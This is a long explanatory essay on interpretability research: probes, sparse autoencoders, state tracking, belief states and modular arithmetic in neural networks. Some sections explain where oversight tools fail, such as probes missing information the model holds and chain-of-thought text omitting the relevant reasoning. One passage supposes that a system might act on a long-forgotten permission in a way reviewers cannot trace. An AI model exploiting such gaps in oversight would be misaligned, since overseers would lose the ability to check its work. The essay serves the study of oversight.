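# How machine thinking that differs from human thinking affects the interpretability and oversight of AI

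## What it means for a machine to think unlike a person

Interpretability is the study of which quantities an AI system computes, in what order, and how they lead to its output. Oversight is the broader task of checking that the system does what people want, whether by testing it, reading its work or looking inside it. Both are hard because nobody writes the procedures that modern AI systems follow. Engineers design a training process that produces these procedures by adjusting the numbers in a neural network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that developers do not need to understand the procedures and almost never do.

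Only some of the procedures AI systems use resemble what a person would do, but most methods for checking these systems rely partly on the expectation of that resemblance.

### Inside a language model

Much of the research concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and another step processes the information at each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one. One run through all the layers is called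 a forward pass, and here it yields "Austin". To write more, the model runs again with "Austin" added to the text.

A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would probably think of Texas before answering "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for that step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They found a pattern of activations that stood for Texas, although the word "Texas" appeared nowhere in the text. The word "Dallas" activated this pattern, which combined with a pattern for "capital" to make the output "Austin" more likely. Such a pattern counts as a representation if it reliably tracks something and the network uses it in later computation. The model took two steps of reasoning within one forward pass, while also using a more direct shortcut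 from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The model could also have written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before its answer. Intermediate reasoning written out like this is called a chain of thought. It can help the model reach the answer, because every token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, information moves only upwards through the layers within a pass. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through written text, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through the text at some point.

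### One answer, two procedures

Suppose two people check whether milk is still good, one by reading the date on the carton and the other by smelling it. They agree on most mornings, and nobody could tell their methods apart from their verdicts alone. But the person who reads the date will use sour milk if the carton has been left in the sun for an afternoon, and the person who smells it will do so if she has a heavy cold. Months of agreement in ordinary conditions would not show which failure to expect.

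AI systems provide many examples of this. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. These cues work on typical photographs, but a model that relies on fingers may fail to recognise a fish on a plate with no hand in view.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a giant lookup table of memorised sums with a general algorithm for addition. A table that covers every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and makes no mistakes within that range, but only the algorithm can handle larger numbers. They use the contrast to argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a procedure is, not on whether it resembles the human way of adding. By this standard, a network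 with a general method can add even if no person would do it that way, unlike the table. Real networks can contain both memorised answers and a general method, which can interfere with each other. In such cases, there is no single answer to which procedure the network uses.

### Five kinds of difference

"Unlike a person" can mean at least five things, and they come apart.

A system may follow a different procedure from a person's. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. A person might add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which roughly means it treated the numbers as waves.

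The steps may also take place in a different medium. In the Dallas example, the model finds the state and then its capital, as a schoolchild would. A supervisor can follow this procedure if the model writes "Texas" down, but nobody can read the step directly if the model leaves it in the activations. Conversely, a model could write out a very odd procedure line by line in plain English.

A machine could also differ from people in its concepts. Russian requires its speakers to distinguish lighter from darker blue, while English has one general word for both. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) mention this example in *Xeno-Interpretability*, but go on to suggest something much stronger, that some of a model's own distinctions (its model-native representations) match no concept people have. A system with such concepts could still reason with them in quite ordinary steps.

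Machines also differ from people in which tasks are easy for them and which are hard. A model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, outperforms people at guessing the next token of a text. Other networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do at all. Yet Sharkey and colleagues also cite 2023 research in which leading models struggled to learn how new objects made of simple lights and shapes worked, a task a four-year-old could manage. That gap may have since closed. In general, success at a hard task is decent evidence that a person will also do well at easier tasks of the same sort, but it is weaker evidence for a model.

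The fifth difference is speed and scale, which can make a system hard to oversee even if it reasons as a person does. It could think exactly like a careful accountant, in clear prose, and still produce ten thousand pages overnight, more than its supervisors could review.

A machine that thinks unlike a person does not necessarily have different goals. Pachocki argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the different origin of machine intelligence is a reason not to assume that it shares human principles. But adding numbers with waves does not show that a network has unusual goals, and a network that reasons in familiar steps could still have them.

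### What each tool takes for granted

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for the Dallas example, a researcher would collect sentences about American towns, label each with its state, record the model's activations for each sentence, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about the state. The model may not use that information, however, since Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

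Probes are trained on labels that people supply, so a probe can find only a property that somebody already had in mind. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that, across the field, methods that start from human labels mostly find what people can already name. A long list of successful probes therefore makes a model look familiar, even if the model also contains properties that nobody has thought to label.

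In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas pattern in the Dallas prompt and switched on a California pattern found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for the Texas step than any correlation. When they inserted patterns for places that were not American states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, perhaps because those representations fitted less naturally into the mechanism.

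An intervention is useful only if the researcher has picked a contrast that matters. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". The swap can reveal which parts of the network make the difference between Rome and Paris, but not which parts make the answer a city, because those do the same thing in both runs. Altered activations can also put a network into states that it never enters in normal use, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

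Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, apparently because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Researchers try to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network with a very wide middle layer. They train it, without labels, to reproduce the model's activations while keeping only a few of its middle units active at a time. Ideally, each unit then corresponds to one feature, such as Texas. A person or another model names the unit after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

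Human assumptions return when researchers name the features an autoencoder finds. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project their own understanding onto unfamiliar concepts, and that this way of naming yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in the space of activations. Even before the naming, the method relies on the assumptions that features behave like directions that add together and that only a few are active at once. The autoencoder loses whatever does not fit. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million units, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, counts a feature as scientifically useful only when causal evidence accompanies the interpretation.

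The number of features is also a problem. Lindsey and colleagues used a model related to the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features. A person reading one label a second without stopping would need almost a year to read them all. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common these mechanisms are.

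A model's chain of thought is already in words, but relying on it assumes that the model wrote down the relevant reasoning and that the words have their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues believe that both assumptions hold for difficult enough tasks in the models of 2025. The first depends on the architecture, which forces a model to write out its reasoning only when a task requires more steps than the network can take internally. On easier tasks, the text may leave out the part that mattered. The second depends on habit, since models learn from human writing and tend to keep using language as people do, though nothing in the architecture guarantees that they will.

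A behavioural evaluation gives a model tasks and records what it does, without looking inside. It has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal ways of assessing construct validity to psychological testing, where researchers studied things like personality that nobody can verify directly. Tests for people rely on knowledge about people. For example, a pupil who gets twenty random sums right can almost certainly do the twenty-first, because pupils do not memorise thousands of sums, but a model might have. Millière and Rathkopf argue more generally that inferences from psychological experiments rest on background assumptions about how humans operate, and that there is no prior reason to think these hold for language models. Even so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*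 (2026), AI researchers mostly report scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, as if the score were the capability.

A model's failure on a test can be as misleading as its success. In a false-belief test, the subject has to work out what somebody with mistaken information will think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can't answer in the required format may still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to different continuations of the story. Anthropomorphism is the mistake of seeing human traits in a model too readily. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite mistake anthropocentric bias, which means judging a model by human standards without a good reason and so missing competence that takes another form.

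That leaves human review, in which a person reads the model's answer, sometimes with its chain of thought or a record of its actions, and decides whether the work is sound. Reviewers know what mistakes look like from years of seeing colleagues make them. A tired analyst who misreads one column has usually made other careless mistakes that alert the reviewer, but a model's error may be the only flaw in its work. Review also depends on the reviewer having enough time and knowledge to notice errors.

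### Whether unfamiliar means unreadable

A system that thinks less like a person is not necessarily harder to oversee, because human thinking is also hard to read. Sharkey and colleagues observe that nobody has a mechanistic account of how people compose text. Public institutions have long relied on people despite this. When a government agency relies on experts, the experts document their reasons, but the record doesn't show what actually happened in their heads. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on AI and the state, notes that such a record creates accountability for what the experts say they did.

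Researchers can record a neural network's activations, then run the same input again with one pattern altered. Nobody can do this with a human expert's thoughts. The legal paper suggests that such experiments could one day allow a more searching review than any human expert undergoes, to the extent that interpretability works. Interpretability is far from allowing this, with a success rate of one prompt in four.

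The small network that did clock arithmetic used a method that few people would think of, yet researchers later worked out what it was. Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin by the method a schoolchild would use, but to find this out researchers had to build a replacement model with 30 million features, which even in the successful cases captured only a small fraction of what Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing. Size probably explains most of this difference in difficulty, and the strangeness of the method very little, since the small network was a toy with a single task and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product.

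## How models keep track of a changing situation

Claude 3.5 Haiku needed two steps to get from Dallas to Austin, but the facts did not change along the way. In much ordinary text, a character leaves the room, a program overwrites a variable, or a clerk moves stock between shelves, and the right next word depends on the situation after all the changes. Keeping track of that situation is called state tracking. A person would probably do this by holding the current situation in mind and updating it at every change. Researchers have looked for a representation that is updated this way inside several kinds of network, and they did not find one in some of the cases they studied most closely.

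### Eight swaps, two ways

The usual laboratory version of the problem is permutation composition, in which a model must give the final order of a row of objects after several rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) chose this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* partly because a 1986 proof showed that many other state-tracking problems, such as simulating simple machines or evaluating logical expressions, can be solved by translating them into the five-object version.

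Take five objects, A to E, and eight swaps. The obvious method is to do them one after another:

| Swap | Places exchanged | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | E C A B D |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | C E D B A |
| 7 | 2 and 4 | C B D E A |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | C B E D A |

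Each row depends on the one before, so this takes eight steps, and no amount of extra machinery will shorten it.

The other method combines the swaps before applying them. Together, swaps 1 and 2 put the second object first, the third object second and the first object third, and leave the rest alone. The digits 23145 describe this result, with each digit giving the place an object came from. Swaps 3 and 4 together make 52314, swaps 5 and 6 make 21543, and swaps 7 and 8 make 14235. None of these four results depends on another, so a machine can work them all out at once. In a second round, it combines the first two into 53124 and the last two into 24153. A third round combines those into 32541, which turns A B C D E into C B E D A, the same answer as before.

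Computer scientists call this an associative scan. It works because the moves can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. Each extra round doubles the number of moves it can handle, so 16 moves take four rounds and 1,000 take ten.

Few people shuffling cups would do it this way. The result 24153 describes what the last four swaps do to any row, and the machine computes it before working out which row they will act on. The machine does not use the arrangements after the third, fifth, sixth and seventh swaps to reach the final answer. Someone who paused the calculation after the second round to look for A would find that the first four swaps put A in third place, and that the last four move whatever is third to fifth place. The machine would not yet have combined these two results to compute that A ends up fifth.

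### Which method networks learn

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, for three objects and for five. They trained small language models from two open families, GPT-2 and Pythia, to give the arrangement after every move. Then they tried to work out which method the models had learned.

Li and colleagues relied mainly on a causal intervention. They ran a model on one sequence, then on a copy with a different first move, which changes the final answer. During the second run, they restored the activations from the first run at one layer, for every token up to a chosen position, and checked whether the original answer came back. The stretch of text they had to restore doubled with each layer, as expected in a network that uses a scan. In a network that works step by step, it would have grown by only one position per layer. The share of sequences whose final arrangement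 a probe could read also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, which is consistent with a scan. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models.

Some of the models also used a shortcut. Any rearrangement can be made with swaps, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. This is called its parity. Eight swaps make an even rearrangement, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. A transformer can easily work out parity because it only has to count the odd moves, and their order doesn't matter. These models had attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) in their early layers that picked out the odd moves. The models worked out the parity first, then used something like a scan to choose among the remaining orders.

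Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, then got sharply worse on longer ones. The models that used a plain scan generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than those with the shortcut. The models with the shortcut began to get the arrangement wrong before the parity, so at some lengths their wrong answers still tended to have the right parity. Li and colleagues suspect that the second stage in these models relies on something brittle, perhaps memorisation.

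Small differences in training could determine which method a model learned. In some cases, two training runs differed only in the order of their examples. Pythia models that had already been trained on ordinary text tended to learn the plain scan, while untrained ones tended to learn the shortcut. When Li and colleagues taught a model parity first, it went on to learn the shortcut. So two networks with the same design, data and score on short tests can start to fail at different input lengths.

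A failed probe can also be misleading. In some of the models that used the plain scan, no linear probe could find the parity at any layer, even though these models gave the right arrangement, which determines the parity. A researcher who tested only for parity might have concluded that the models had lost track of the arrangement.

Li and colleagues trained these small models for this one task. The patterns they looked for must appear if a model uses a given method, but finding them doesn't prove that it does. The results don't show whether models use anything similar for situations described in ordinary language.

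### Why the number of layers matters

A scan needs more rounds for longer sequences, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The number of rounds grows slowly, from seven for a hundred moves to sixteen for 64,000, but each round may take more than one layer, and the network must also perform other computations.

In theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which most computer scientists believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can track five objects through sequences of every length in a single pass. A fixed number of layers is enough to track three objects. A chain of thought avoids this limit by adding passes.

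A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries an internal state from each token to the next, so its chain of computation grows with the text. This made older recurrent networks slow to train. Newer ones, called linear recurrent networks, update their state by a simple multiplication that computers can do in parallel. Whether they can follow swaps depends on a small detail of their design.

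DeltaNet, one of the newer designs, multiplies its state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ at each token before writing in new information. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a vector of length one, and β is a number that sets the strength of the update. Suppose the state holds two numbers, a and b, and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, so the difference between them is lost. With β = 2, it swaps them. Early versions kept β between 0 and 1, so in exact arithmetic they could shrink or erase the difference but not swap the numbers. Letting β go up to 2 removes that restriction.

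Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested this on a task closer to real language modelling. They trained networks only to predict the next token in records of Python sessions, in which a program repeatedly rearranges five variables and occasionally prints part of the result. In all five training runs, a DeltaNet with the wider range of β learned to track the variables, even in sessions longer than those it was trained on. A transformer of about the same size, 280 million parameters, never learned to do so. The researchers also fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ordinary language, which could track the simpler swaps only when the program printed its variables very often.

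### Looking it up when somebody asks

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing language models on a task in plain English. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives a series of instructions, such as putting the watch into Box 1, removing the jar from Box 2, or moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue. There are 100 possible objects, and each box holds at most three.

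A person reading these instructions would probably keep a list of what was in each box and update it after each instruction. If CodeLlama-13B, the model that Tang and colleagues studied most, kept such a list, a probe should be able to detect it. So they trained two sets of probes on the activations at the last word before the answer. The global probes predicted which box, if any, each object was in. The local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question.

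The researchers scored both sets of probes on objects that the text had mentioned, since unmentioned objects are easy to classify as being nowhere. The global probes stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. A third set reliably detected whether the text had mentioned an object. So when the model answers, it has information about which objects are present and fairly accurate information about what is in Box 1, but it does not have a readable list of the contents of all seven boxes.

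Tang and colleagues conclude that the model leaves the changes where they are in the text and gathers the relevant ones in parallel when the question arrives. If the model instead went through the history of Box 1 layer by layer once it knew which box mattered, probes for the box's earlier contents should work best in earlier layers, but they did not. Probes applied to the instructions that changed a box also could not recover what it held at that point.

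Researchers could trace part of this lookup. When the text puts an object in a box, some attention heads link the box's number to the object's position in the text. When the question mentions the same number, other heads fetch that position, rather than the object's name, and pass it to the last word. A final group of heads then uses the position to find the object and copy its name.

CodeLlama-13B was not very good at the task, which limits what these results can show. On questions about boxes with something in them, it gave exactly the right contents between 2% and 29% of the time, depending on the number of changes. Parts of the list may therefore be missing because the model had lost track. The local probes were also less accurate than their score suggests, since 43% of the objects they placed in the box were not there. However, the layer-by-layer test used only questions that the model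 had answered correctly, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which did considerably better on the task, showed the same contrast between global and local probes. The model may also keep a list in some form that simple probes cannot read.

The best evidence that Tang and colleagues understood the model comes from how it handles removal. When told to remove the jar from Box 2, CodeLlama-13B marks the word "jar" in the instruction with a kind of tag, rather than crossing the jar off a list of the box's contents. The tag later makes the model less likely to name a jar in any answer. When the researchers erased the tag from the activations at the object's name, the removed object reappeared in the model's answers. Erasing the matching signal at the box's number had no effect, which indicates that the model wasn't using that signal, even though a probe could read it there very well.

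In the original task, this crude method is good enough. There is only one jar, so once it has gone from Box 2 it has gone from everywhere. But it should fail whenever the box matters, and Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three such situations. The percentages show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone from everywhere:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
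|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag repaired between 59% and 74% of the failures in the first two situations. It repaired a smaller share in the third, where the model also has to get the order of two instructions right. The larger model rarely failed there, so it must have an additional way of handling order.

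No score on the original task would have revealed any of this. The researchers found the weakness by examining the model's internals, then confirmed it by testing the model's behavior.

### Models with a readable board

Board games seem to tell the opposite story. Tang and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 study whose authors trained a model on synthetic games of Othello and could read the state of the board from its activations. Karvonen reported in 2024 that language models trained to play chess also develop a model of the board. (Holding the current position is a separate matter from looking ahead to future ones, which some chess networks also do.)

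The two findings may well be compatible, because tracking everything helps the model more in one task than in the other. In a game, the model effectively needs to know the whole board at every move, since whether a move in one corner is legal can depend on pieces in another. The box task has only one question, about one box, at the end, so the model gains little by keeping the other six up to date until then.

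The text also reveals more in the box task than in Othello. The answer is always a word that has already appeared next to the number of a box, so a model can look it up. A move in Othello turns over discs that the record of the game does not name, so searching for the last mention of a square does not reveal its colour. Tang and colleagues suspect that explicit mentions make models less likely to track changes as they happen. They offer the same explanation for why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, whose models had to give the full arrangement after every move.

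Training history is a third difference. A network trained only on Othello can use all its capacity to model the game, while CodeLlama-13B has to handle many kinds of text. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most. Being able to decode the board from a network also doesn't prove that the network updates it as a player would. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of an Othello model that attributed the model's performance to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many small rules that each cover some positions.

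### Tracking probabilities instead of facts

In all these tasks the changes are certain. But often a reader can only guess at the situation behind a text, and then it is best to track a set of probabilities. An exact theory of how to do this makes unusually precise predictions about what the activations should look like.

Suppose a hidden machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Someone who starts watching in the middle doesn't know which of the three phases comes next, so each has a probability of 1/3. Then a 1 appears. The 0 phase could not have produced it, the 1 phase was certain to, and the random phase had an even chance. That makes the 1 phase twice as likely as the random phase to have produced it. The machine has now moved on, so the random phase comes next with probability 2/3 and the 0 phase with probability 1/3. If a 0 appears next, the same reasoning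 gives the 0 phase and the 1 phase a probability of 1/2 each for the following step.

These sets of probabilities are belief states. In general, if η is the current belief (a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state) and the token x appears, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

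After the 1 and the 0, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was before the observer had seen any digits. But the observer's beliefs about the phase have changed. If the next digit is 1, the observer will know that the 1 phase produced it, whereas a 1 at the start could have come from either of two phases. A system that only had to predict the next digit could ignore this difference, but it would predict the digits after that less accurately.

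In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of hidden machines like this one. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a single state. For one of the machines, the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the map's output, emerging gradually over training. It did not appear when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

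A second machine had 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched those between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (0.31). The network kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token. However, these distinctions could be read only from all the layers together and had partly disappeared by the last layer. In related toy experiments, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a different fractal in the intermediate activations, which does not match the beliefs. A probe at the wrong depth can therefore miss a belief that the network represents.

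These networks were tiny and had been trained on nothing else. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this limitation by testing six open language models that had never trained on such data. They fed each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden machines. After enough letters, linear probes could read the correct beliefs from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Putting an unrelated belief into this part of the activations made the models' predictions much worse, while putting in the right one left them about as good as before.

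The models' final predictions did not use all the information in their activations. On typical machines, the main model in the study predicted about as well as a simple rule that looks back four or five letters. For most combinations of model and machine, the researchers could get better predictions from the activations than the model itself produced. Judging these models by their output alone would therefore underestimate how much they had inferred.

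The letter sequences produced by a hidden machine are very different from English. To test more realistic text, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its choice of words. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. But a control network, whose training text used the same eight states with random jumps between them, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the result comes from recognising the current state by its effect on the words, and only a little from knowing how the states follow one another. Results from large models can also mislead, because several features that each cover part of a topic can together form the shape that the theory predicts without representing any mixture of possibilities. *Finding Belief Geometries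 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this a tiling artifact.

Belief states and the box task suggest different things about how much a model keeps track of. The theory of belief states describes the information an ideal predictor needs, which in the box task is the contents of all seven boxes at every moment, because the next question might be about any of them. A transformer doesn't have to store all of this, because it can use attention to retrieve much of it from the earlier text. Recurrent networks can't look back at the text, and they can also have trouble representing uncertainty. Siems and colleagues show that on some sequences, the natural way for a linear recurrent network to store probabilities makes the numbers shrink exponentially, even though the same kind of network tracks known swaps very well.

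### How well current models do

The models in the box task are old, and newer models are much larger and better trained. The best recent evidence on stronger models comes from StateBench, a set of problems introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Its four levels of difficulty correspond to things a program can do with a variable. At the easiest level, each variable gets a value once and keeps it. At the second, the program can overwrite that value. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5. At the fourth, variables can take each other's values, including by swapping them.

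The upper levels are hard because very little of the program can be skipped. At the second level, a reader can find a variable's value by looking for the last time the program set it and ignoring everything before. Transformers are good at this kind of lookup. But if the program adds 5, then 3, then 8, every step affects the answer, and a mistake in any of them makes it wrong.

StateBench tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from September 2026. All four did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their performance fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. The paper does not report how much reasoning the models could write out or whether they could use tools, and a model that can run code could execute the program instead of tracking it by reading. The result is best read as a limit on tracking by reading, and it is probably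 weak evidence of what an agent with a computer can do.

The same team trained small networks from scratch on sequences of up to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Networks with recurrent parts handled the first three levels at every length, or very nearly, but failed at the hardest level once the sequences were long enough. Transformers broke down on longer sequences even at the easiest level, and did not fully learn the hardest level even at the lengths they had trained on. Wording also affected performance. Open models with seven billion parameters did better on a problem about magic numbers hidden in an essay than on the same problem about cells in a spreadsheet, whereas a person with a spreadsheet would not find that version harder.

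### What a reader of activations would see

Suppose a model is managing a company's files, and a supervisor wants to check partway through whether it has registered that a certain folder is gone. She trains a probe to read the state of every folder from the model's latest activations. If the model works like CodeLlama-13B, the probe will find almost nothing, because the model won't work out the folder's state until something makes it relevant. She might conclude that the model has lost track of the folder, even though it would have answered correctly if asked. A better design would ask a copy of the model about the folder and then read the copy's activations. It would also test for shortcuts that can result from looking up states on demand, such as treating a file as deleted everywhere because the model deleted it from one place.

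A system that did keep an exact, persistent record might be easier to supervise. Everything it retained about the situation would be in one place, and anyone who worked out the format could read it at any time. Siems and colleagues came close to reading such a record in their DeltaNet. Only one head in the network, in layer 12, consistently set β to 2, the value that a swap requires. When they restricted that head to smaller values, the network lost track of the variables. The same restriction on any other head in the layer made no difference. They had located the part of the network that did the tracking but had not yet read the arrangement of the variables from it.

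Such a record could also make supervision harder. A system with perfect recall of a month's work could act on a permission that somebody granted in the first week and everybody has since forgotten, and a reviewer who saw only the action would not know the basis for it. Both this risk and the hope that the record would be readable are conjecture. The evidence for an exact tracker comes from networks of a few hundred million parameters tested on artificial programs, and even those make tracking errors when the hardest sequences get long enough. A large system might store its record in a format that nobody manages to decode, and its supervisors would then be unable to read a record more complete than their own memory.

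## How models calculate and count

A network that adds or counts has to represent quantities in its activations. In the best-understood cases, networks encode numbers as points on circles and curves and calculate by manipulating those points geometrically. Researchers have worked out these procedures in unusual detail, partly because every sum has one right answer and they can test a network on every sum in a given range.

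### Adding by rotation

A five-hour shift that starts at ten o'clock ends at three. Mathematicians call this kind of clock arithmetic addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network memorised these and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training it began to get nearly all the others right, so it must have found a method.

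The method treats each number as a position on a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour covers 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is three o'clock. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can't simply add the angles. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two identities that many people meet at school:

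cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 10 are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 5 are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point with coordinates 0 and 1 is at 90 degrees, as expected. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

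With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network solves this by using five circles at once. Going up by one covers a different angle on each circle, so a number next to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number just above it scores about −2.

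Nanda and colleagues found the products from these identities in the network's activations. They also tested the explanation causally by removing frequencies. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies that correspond to the circles, but it did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95%.

### The same circle with another algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can arrange numbers in a circle without adding them by the method above. They trained two similar networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with its attention held constant. Both placed the numbers on circles. The first used the method above, which they call the Clock. The second couldn't easily multiply coordinates together, because attention makes that possible, and it learned a different method.

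The second network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 5 add up to 3, and their midpoint falls on a certain straight line through the centre. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3, such as 2 and 1, falls on the same line. Midpoints of pairs with a different sum fall on a different line, so the network only has to work out which line is closest. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like pizza slices.

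Unlike the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the sums of pairs that sit opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite, such as 10 and 5, give a weak signal because their midpoint is close to the centre. The network compensates by running several imperfect copies of the algorithm on different circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to fewer circles, it got 32.8% of sums right with one and 91.4% with three.

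This weakness also helped identify the algorithm. In the Pizza network, but not the Clock network, the right answer's score depended on how far apart the two inputs were. When only one circle was left in place, a formula for the Pizza algorithm accounted for 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. This may correctly describe what the networks have in common, but predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong still requires knowing which of the two methods it uses.

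Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed much messier, because the usual analysis turned up every frequency instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which the analysis put the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them gives 3⁵, which is 5. A network that works with the exponents can therefore multiply by adding them, which it can do by rotation. When the study ordered the numbers by their exponents, a few clean frequencies appeared.

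### Numbers on a helix

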